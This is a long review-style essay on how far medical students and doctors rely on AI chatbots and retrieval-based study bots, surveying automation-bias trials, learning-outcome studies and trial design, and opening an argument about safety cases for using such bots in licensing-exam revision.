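Trust is believing that a tool's answers are good, and reliance is acting on them. The two often don't match. A student may say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and still copy a chatbot's dose into revision notes because finding the guideline takes longer. Students' opinions of NotebookLM and NeuroBot TA are therefore evidence of trust, but only weak evidence of reliance.

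Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A student who writes down the outdated 250 mg dose of ceftriaxone makes an error of commission, while one who never learns that a throat infection needs a follow-up test, because the bot didn't mention it, makes an error of omission. Most experiments plant wrong answers, so we learn much less from them about omissions.

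Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure reliance with two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

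Someone who copies every answer scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Ideally both rates would be close to 100%. Both assume the person had an answer before the AI replied, but students often ask a bot because they don't have one.

### Why a learner is worse placed than a doctor

A doctor who reads an incorrect dose of "250 mg" may notice the error because they remember prescribing 500 mg last week. A student has nothing to compare the number with, because they are using the bot to learn the dose.

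Orson Xu of Columbia University led a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors. Xu's explanation is that an expert can test the AI's reasoning against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may take it as further evidence for the answer. Among members of the public, written explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

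The clearest figures on experience come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

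| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A school that tested a bot only on questions it answers correctly could therefore conclude that first-year students use it as safely as their lecturers do.

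In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback also lowered students' accuracy more than that of qualified staff. Correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about the same as for participants overall (13.4), but wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points, against 4.8 overall. The overall figures include the students, so the qualified staff must have lost less than 4.8 points. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on pictures of eardrums. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy in general but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

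Those were all image-reading tasks, whereas a study bot answers in text. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* comes closer. It asked final-year students to judge ten answers that GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, had given to clinical scenarios, five of them wrong. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, a later paper on feedback in medical teaching, reports that the students identified the AI's errors with 56% accuracy. If that means they judged 56% of all ten answers correctly, they did little better than chance, even though they were close to qualifying.

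### Trials with medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to exam revision, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations to three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 USMLE-style questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations were plausible and often started from accurate premises. The figures below come from Solan's (2026) news report on the trial, *Study*.

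| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Multiplying the rows shows that students chose the promoted wrong option for about 64% of all questions when the AI argued for it, and about 20% when they had no help. Confidence rose by the same amount whether the explanation was right or wrong. This matters because doubt is what prompts students to check a textbook. Students who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

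*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports something similar in radiology residents, who changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing AI output but the reading itself in only 9.7%. Some of these changes may come from looking twice, since no group did a second reading without AI.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than true ones do good. The evidence of harm is convincing, but the lack of benefit is odd. Students who followed a wrong explanation to its answer most of the time should also have followed a right one, yet those given correct explanations scored only 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less plainly to an option. Students without help scored 21%, about what blind guessing gives on five-option questions, so they had almost no knowledge with which to resist a wrong explanation.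 Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, add that the test was artificial and unsupervised. Real bots are also wrong far less often than the one in the misleading group, which was wrong every time.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found students much harder to sway. Their 186 fourth-year students chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases. Each student then read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students changed only about 15% of their answers. The researchers compare this with an average "weight of advice" of 0.30 in earlier studies, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, and conclude that students give AI too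 little weight. The comparison is loose, because a student choosing between two diagnoses can't partly adopt the advice. Both diagnoses were also defensible, so keeping the original answer wasn't an error.

Kıyak's students didn't behave as if AI were always right. *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, a 2024 viewpoint article, associates medical students with that belief, partly because they grew up with technology. But Kıyak's students had more training than Teng's, and they had committed to a diagnosis before the AI contradicted them. A student who asks a study bot a question before trying to answer it is probably more like Teng's students.

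*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that the chatbot and the students made themselves, rather than planted ones. After a lecture on the limits of AI, 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94, so more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed did worse. The weakest students gained most, but the study had no comparison group. Some of their gain could be chance, since people with an unluckily low first score tend to do better the second time.

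Hayden and colleagues also conclude that students didn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because both the improved and the worsened groups rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped, so a student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot was right to rate it influential, even if the change was for the worse.

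In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. They must have rejected or improved on some of its wrong suggestions.

### Trials that tested only doctors

Two of the most informative experiments did not include students. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according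 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases where the advice was sound. If the flawed cases caused all of the loss, the physicians' reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points, even though they had been trained and were free to ignore the AI.

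Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, a tool much more like a RAG study bot, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the cited passages with its answer. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 physicians in dermatology answered unaided, saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so the physicians didn't simply accept whatever CORA answered.

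The citations made a large difference to what they did when CORA was wrong.

| Situation | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Fifteen times, a specialist gave up a right answer after reading a passage that seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration. A passage on the right disease and the right drug can look like proof without containing the fact needed to answer the question. However, the last row has only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found the answer persuasive before reading the passage generously, in which case the citation didn't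 cause the switch.

The physicians also checked more than most students would. They opened every passage because the study required it, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. Students would probably do worse, but neither this trial nor the Pakistani one tested that.

### What people check in practice

The two Bristol students interviewed about NotebookLM described checking its answers. One told Athavale and colleagues that students don't use just one tool and would cross-reference the textbook and lecture slides. That may be true, but a student might also say it to appear careful to two lecturers who help write the cohort's exam questions. The researchers had no usage data, so they couldn't compare the claim with behaviour. A school with its own bot could easily log how often students open cited passages, which would be more useful than another survey.

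The Dartmouth students who used NeuroBot TA to check facts may not have checked its answers against another source. Thomas Thesen, who built the bot, told Dartmouth that students often lack the expertise to identify hallucinations.

The students also rushed to the bot before examinations, when they have the least time to verify anything, though the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The small number of cases may have hidden an effect on frequency.

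The largest study of use covers doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners rather than students. Patel and colleagues, in an analysis published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 13.9% of the questions were about diagnosis. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a post on a Swiss blog about medical AI, puts treatment at 33.1% of physicians' questions. Jeannot points out that most published tests of such tools concern diagnosis and examination questions, so their reliability on treatment is largely unknown.

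Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of clinicians' questions fell outside their own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is partly an effect of the categories, since emergency doctors treat every kind of illness and a heart question is not really outside their field. Still, even the lowest figure means that doctors in every specialty often ask about subjects where, a little like students, they are less able to spot an error.

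Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most, followed by residents and fellows. In an editorial alongside the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted the source properly or that the source applies to the patient. They leave open whether ready-made summaries strengthen young doctors' learning or spare them the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Patel and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or the effect on patients. Three of them work for OpenEvidence, which licenses content from the publisher of *JAMA*.

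### Counting the errors that get through

A more accurate bot can leave students with more wrong beliefs if they check it less. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and c the share of wrong answers that users catch. The number of wrong beliefs per 1,000 answers is

1,000 × e × (1 − c)

The next table uses invented numbers for a plain chatbot that users regard with some suspicion and a RAG bot whose citations reassure them.

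| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share caught | Wrong beliefs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| RAG bot | 60 | 10% | 54 |

The RAG bot makes 40 fewer errors and still does slightly more harm. It would be the less harmful option if its users caught more than one error in six, but schools don't currently measure how many errors students catch.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of c for specialists. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31, about a third of the 92. In the other 44 they started with a wrong answer and never finished with the right one. Those 44 are the closest match to a student who doesn't know the answer. The physicians may have doubted CORA in some of them without knowing the right answer, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything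 up, whereas a student can.

To find out which row of the table describes a real pair of bots, a school would have to measure several things:

- How often is each bot wrong on the questions its own students ask? MedQA scores can't answer this.
- How many of those errors do students reject, for each bot separately? Errors need to be about as rare as in normal use. The trials above made between 30% and 100% of the advice wrong, and a student who has just read twenty good answers has less reason to doubt the next one.
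- How many right answers do students reject? Suspicion has a cost too.
- How many questions do students ask? A bot they trust may get twice as many, which would double both the wrong beliefs and the right ones.
- What do students still believe a few weeks later, without the bot?

A course could randomly assign students to one of two bots and plant a few errors to test whether they notice them, as long as it corrected the errors well before the examination.

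### Getting people to check

Chatbots usually carry a general warning, which seems to have almost no effect. Kıyak and colleagues showed half of their students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. Few students in either group followed the AI, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce, and the trial doesn't rule out an effect on more trusting users.

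More specific information may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students, not specifically medical students, played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Telling them about the risk of AI error reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians had to consider how far to trust the AI but weren't warned when they trusted it too much. Their accuracy didn't improve, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

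Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined general and specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and the average rating from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

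A study bot could show a similar traffic light, but planted errors are probably easier for other models to catch than a bot's own mistakes. Three models trained on much the same text may have learned the same outdated dose and all rate it green.

Having learners answer before they see the AI's answer has better support. In Orson Xu's study, people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, even if they were physicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that making users commit to a first hypothesis may therefore reduce overreliance. This works well for practice questions, because a bot can withhold its explanation until the student has picked an option. It helps less when a student asks what a drug does and has no idea of the answer.

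Few researchers report how long checking takes. Chanda and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or roughly 75 to 110 seconds each. For each question, participants answered unaided, rated every cited passage and then made a final choice. At that pace, the 36 minutes that osteopathic students spent with AI in a three-hour session would cover between 19 and 29 questions. Students searching whole lecture slides would need longer than Chanda's participants, who were specialists reading highlighted passages. The study had no comparison group that skipped the ratings, so the extra time may have given little protection.

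## Whether students learn more with these tools

A study bot could give only correct answers and still leave students unprepared for an examination, which they sit without it. The useful measure of learning is therefore a test taken without the bot, preferably some weeks later. Many studies instead measure how well students do while using the tool or how much they like it, and neither reliably predicts what they will remember.

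### Better practice, worse tests

The clearest warning comes from a mathematics trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

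One group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' input and withheld the answer. Neither program used retrieval. All the pupils then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group.

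| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

If the textbook group had solved 30 of 100 practice problems, GPT Base users would have solved about 44 and GPT Tutor users about 68. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both programs worked very well.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch". A tutor version of GPT-4 removed most of the harm to learning, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus study bot, rightly warns against reading that result as a learning gain.

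*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use. It analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI had reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. The study was observational, so the researchers relied on differences in how easily AI could solve each problem and whether anyone supervised the work. The paper also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but left people less persistent and less successful once they worked alone.

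### Retrieval practice

In psychology, retrieval practice means recalling an answer from memory before checking it. The effort strengthens the memory, and a failed attempt shows the student what to revise. *Feasibility and Perceived Impact of an AI-Assisted Pre-Matriculation Study Strategies Curriculum* lists retrieval practice among the techniques that give better long-term retention than standard study methods. Question banks and flash cards work this way, and students who use them tend to do better on the USMLE, although keener students probably use them more.

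A bot that answers at once lets students skip recall. A student who covers the gonorrhoea slide and tries to remember the dose of ceftriaxone practises recall even if they fail. If they ask a course bot instead, they read "500 mg" a few seconds later without having tried to remember it. Looking the dose up in a textbook skips recall too, but a bot makes this much easier, particularly when a student gets stuck halfway through a practice question. Better grounding doesn't help, because students skip recall whether the bot's answer is well sourced or invented.

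Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading". *The cognitive paradox of AI in education* describes a study by Akgun and Toker of 73 information science undergraduates. Those who took a test before using AI remembered more than those who used it straight away, though memory still declined with prolonged use of AI. Students can make a habit of attempting a question before they ask any bot.

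### A trial in which ordinary chatbots helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half of the students could use AI and had ChatGPT, with no curated corpus, open on their computers. Everyone then took a test alone, and another a week later.

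Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher on the second, where the others averaged 50.0%. The second gain is 0.21 standard deviations, but by a rough calculation, two groups of about 105 students would often differ by 0.14 through chance alone, so it is uncertain whether the gain lasted. Students with access to AI also wrote better unaided essays in the second week, by 0.24 standard deviations, which makes a real effect more likely.

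The researchers also read the ChatGPT logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations; 9% mainly had it write for them; and 27% did both. The gains faded for the 9%, but that group was only about seven students, and they chose how to use the tool. This result fits the idea of lost effort but adds little evidence for it.

This trial and the Turkish one probably had different results because the students had different tasks. Contractor and Reyes's students were meeting a topic for the first time, when a good explanation is useful, and all had the same limited time. The Turkish pupils were practising a skill they could learn only by doing it. Medical students need both explanation and practice, so the same bot might help them understand how the kidney handles sodium when they first study it but harm their revision months later.

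### Tutors that hold back the answer

AI tutors have done fairly well when designed to teach as well as answer questions. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring* describes a randomised crossover study in undergraduate physics, in which students made larger immediate gains with an AI tutor that had built-in teaching guidance than in active-learning classes.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial with Eedi, a mathematics platform. Pupils who had help from LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. Human tutors also praised the questions LearnLM drafted to make pupils think. However, Google was testing its own product, and the 5.5-point gap is modest for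 a trial of this size.

*StudentBench* (2026) is the closest study to exam revision. It covered 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. An AI or human tutor saw each student's mistakes on a first test and taught the student before a second one. Average gains were equivalent, which the researchers defined as within a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors were general models with light guidance. This is good news for students who can't afford a tutor, but comparing two kinds of tutoring can't show whether either is better than an evening of practice questions. The scores came from the study's own tests rather than the official GRE.

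Developers could also make a RAG bot withhold the passages it retrieves until the student has tried to answer. If a student looking up the CDC's ceftriaxone dose guessed 250 mg, the bot might hint that the guidance changed in 2020, let them try again and then show the slide. The model would also have to judge the student's answer, which it could get wrong even with good passages.

### Trials with medical learners

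The most direct test of a RAG tutor in medicine is small. For *Evaluating a ChatGPT-Based Hyponatremia Teaching Module for Internal Medicine Residents*, El Khoury, Sabbouh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 eight pages of a kidney handbook. The bot took residents through cases of hyponatraemia (low blood sodium), asking a multiple-choice question at each step and explaining the answer.

In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, Roark, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested custom versions of ChatGPT that questioned students about two pathology cases. These versions draw on material their makers supply, so they are close to RAG, although the paper doesn't use the term.

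Two larger trials tested other kinds of tools. In *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played patients for students to practise on, apparently without retrieval. An OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination, tests clinical skills at a series of stations, often with actors as patients. *AI Curriculum Mapping Boosts Medical Exam Scores* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from *npj Digital Medicine* that didn't use a chatbot. A language model linked practice questions to curriculum topics, senior clinicians checked the resulting map, and fixed rules then steered students towards their weak topics.

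| Trial | Learners | Comparison | Result with the tool → without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Khoury and colleagues | 28 residents | Own resources, no AI | Quiz: 7.47 → 7.44 out of 10 |
| Roark and colleagues | 44 second-year students, who each tried both methods | Usual preparation | Group discussion: 14.9 → 13.7 out of 16; later examination questions: 1.7 → 1.5 out of 2 |
| Lavigne and colleagues | 247 students early in clinical training | Standard training | Median OSCE score: 11.4 → 10.7 |
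| Curriculum graph (Yesil) | 500 students, of whom 370 finished | Shuffled questions balanced across the curriculum | Final test: 70.2% → 65.1% |

The tied scores in the RAG trial are weak evidence that the bot didn't help. The comparison group had only nine residents, and the spread of scores is compatible with a true difference of about 1.6 points in either direction. Those nine could also consult textbooks and websites for the quiz, so it didn't measure what they knew unaided.

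After using the bot, twelve residents rated their confidence at 3.50 out of 5 and, looking back, rated their earlier confidence at 2.67. Higher confidence without better scores is a bad sign in a tool that can introduce errors that go unnoticed, but the earlier rating relied on memory, and the researchers didn't ask the comparison group about confidence. A kidney specialist on the team read 14 of the conversations and found most of the bot's replies accurate, but the bot misread a blood result in one case and reinforced a resident's wrong answer in another. It made these errors even though its corpus was eight pages on exactly the right subject.

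Roark and colleagues have better evidence of a benefit. The teachers who scored the discussions didn't know who had used the bot, and in both cases the students who had used it did better. On the end-of-block examination questions, students got about 74 of 88 right for the case they had prepared with the bot and 66 for the other, but chance could explain that gap. A short quiz a few days after each discussion showed no benefit.

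The bot's users may also have studied longer. Of the 26 who left comments, 16 said the bot took more time than their usual preparation. The comparison also included some AI use, since 16 of 42 students reported using general chatbots when they prepared in the usual way.

Lavigne's students trained for two and a half months, and the gain was small, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.2 points. The training closely resembled the test, and students have to question a simulated patient themselves, so it can't do their work for them. Borg and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with AI-generated feedback. Students who received it scored 7.39 out of 10 in an eight-minute OSCE, compared with 6.68 for the others, and the rheumatologist who marked them didn't know who had received it.

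The curriculum graph trial most closely resembles revision for a licensing exam. Students worked through 750 practice questions for the Western Medicine Comprehensive examination and then answered 150 more. After adjustment, the gain was 4.9 percentage points, or about seven questions. But 130 students dropped out, and if weaker students left one group more often than the other, the result could be misleading. Yesil suggests that so much work on weak topics tired students out, but this is a guess without the dropout figures for each group. It is also unclear from Yesil's summary whether the researchers assigned students at random. The AI helped choose the questions, so students still had to answer them from memory.

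### Large gains from weaker designs

The most impressive figures on long-term memory come from two Indian studies that didn't randomise students. *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education* (Daniel, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2026) describes four weekly tutorials that included retrieval practice. Students answered difficult questions, justified their choices to ChatGPT (GPT-4), discussed its reply under a teacher's supervision and revised their answers. Teachers referred students to a standard textbook to check ChatGPT's replies.

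The 253 students averaged 12.8 out of 20 at the start and 15.2 straight after the course, a gain of 2.4 points. The average gain was 3.8 points a month later and about 3.7 points three months after the course. The increase after the tutorials ended suggests that other teaching or repeated testing contributed. Half of the classes also started only a week after the other half, so no group went without the tutorials for long.

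Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, had students learn one class of antibiotics from textbooks and, at least a month later, another class with AI. A month after each session, students averaged 7.8 out of 30 on the textbook topic and 15.5 on the AI topic. But every student learned the same drugs with the same method in the same order, so the AI topic may have been easier to remember, or students may have become familiar with the tests. Students chose among ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, so only some used a tool built around their own documents.

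Several trials from 2025 randomised students but were small or short. *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Ng, Siu and colleagues, 2025) compared a specialised chatbot with conventional study in 20 first-year students. *Evaluation of the impact of AI-driven personalized learning platform* (Chen) enrolled 40 students. *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 at Georgetown over two weeks. A trial with two groups of 20 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is several times larger than the effects in Contractor and Reyes's trial.

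*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 randomised trials of many kinds of AI, 12 of which tested tutors based on language models and measured theoretical knowledge. On average, these tutors raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94), which would be a worthwhile gain. But the results varied so much that the researchers expect the effect in a new trial to fall anywhere between −0.81 and 1.88, from a large drop in scores to a very large gain. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

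Most of the 66 trials tested students immediately after they used the tool, and only five tested them again between a week and three months later. None measured how students later treated patients.

### The missing licensing examination trial

No published trial appears to have randomised students to a study bot and then compared their licensing examination results. *Artificial intelligence based personalized student feedback system* (Seneviratne, Manathunga and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAG tool meant "to enhance exam performance" of Sri Lankan students. Its corpus holds advice on studying and stress rather than medicine. The researchers measured users' opinions of the tool, and about half found its examination advice helpful.

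*Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation* (Leong, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4 tool for Singapore's specialist examination in anaesthesia. Twenty-one residents took a mock paper, and the study measured their acceptance of the tool, the tool's marking and whether the residents noticed hallucinations. *The relationship between medical students' usage of ScholarRx Qmax practice questions*, a conference presentation, reports real Step 1 results, but it concerns a question bank, and students chose how much to use it.

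A useful trial would need four groups, each with access for several months before the examination:

- students who study as they like, including with any chatbot they already use;
- students with a current language model and no course corpus;
- students with the same model and a curated corpus, in a bot that answers at once;
- students with that same RAG bot, set to ask for their own answer first.

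Comparing the two groups whose bots answer at once would show how the corpus affects learning, and comparing the two RAG groups would show the effect of making students work to recall answers. Most published trials change the model, the corpus and the teaching style together, so they can't separate these effects.

The trial would have to be large. It would need about 16/d² students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, that is 400 per group, or 1,600 in all. Step 2 CK would be the better outcome because it still gives a numerical score. Step 1 is now pass or fail, and if 90% of students would pass anyway, detecting a rise to 93% would take about 1,350 students per group.

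Students would share a good bot with friends at their school, so researchers might prefer to assign whole schools to each group. That greatly reduces statistical power, because classmates tend to get similar results. With m students per school and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 students per school and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so a trial that would have needed 400 students per group needs about 1,400.

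Researchers would also need students' permission to see their scores, since privacy rules kept Roark and colleagues from seeing even earlier course grades. They would have to analyze all students in their original groups, including those who stopped using the bot, and record study hours so that they don't mistake the effect of extra study time for better teaching. An unaided test some months after the examination would show how much students had retained. Keeping the bot unchanged, as Roark and colleagues did for one semester, would make the results easier to interpret, but students would probably be using newer models by the time the scores arrived.

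## The safety case for and against use in licensing exam study

Schools have to decide whether to offer study bots before any trial has measured their effect on licensing exam results. Engineers handle decisions like this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

### What a safety case has to name

The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. Car making, health care and other industries followed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the bot declines questions that its documents can't answer". The evidence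 might be a test in which the bot declined 48 of 50 such questions. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and here it would need to include reasons to believe that those 50 questions resemble the ones students will type.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety cases for much of its software. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes two mandatory standards, under which the manufacturer assesses the risks of its product and the hospital or general practice that installs it assesses them again for its own setting. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior registered clinician. Each hazard goes into a log with the harm it could do to patients and the measures that reduce it.

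These standards cover software for care professionals, so a revision bot probably falls outside them. They may also change, since NHS England is reviewing both for reasons given in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Their division of labour would still suit a study bot, because OpenAI or Google can test a model in general, but only the school can test it on the school's own slides.

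"Acceptably safe" means little without a specified use, user and comparator. A bot that tells students where a seminar is held can do less damage than one that writes questions about drug doses. A dermatologist may reject a wrong answer that a second-year student copies into revision notes. Every way of studying leaves students with some errors, so a bot's error rate is meaningful only when compared with that of the method it replaces. Lee and colleagues explain that many AI systems have no stable standard of correct behaviour to test against, and their developers often argue instead that the system is no worse than an existing one.

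The choice of comparator can reverse the verdict. Suppose that, per 1,000 questions, a plain chatbot leaves students with 50 wrong beliefs, a textbook leaves them with 10 and the school's bot leaves them with 30. (These numbers are invented.) If students would otherwise have taken a share s of those questions to the chatbot and the rest to the textbook, the alternative leaves

50s + 10(1 − s)

wrong beliefs, which equals 30 when s is 0.5. At a school where s is 0.8, the alternative leaves 42 and the bot is an improvement. Where s is 0.2, the alternative leaves 18, and the same bot does harm.

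This section considers whether a RAG bot is acceptably safe as a supplement to question banks, textbooks and teachers in licensing exam study, compared with what students would otherwise use. It doesn't cover decisions about patients. The two harms to weigh are false beliefs that students take into the exam or onto the wards, and weaker recall because the bot did the work for them.

### The argument for the bots

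Students already study with chatbots that no school has checked. *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* cites surveys in which between 52% and 90% of medical students had used AI tools for studying. In *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, a Saudi survey, more than 86% of respondents used ChatGPT often or always. If a school offers no alternative, these students will keep using unchecked chatbots.

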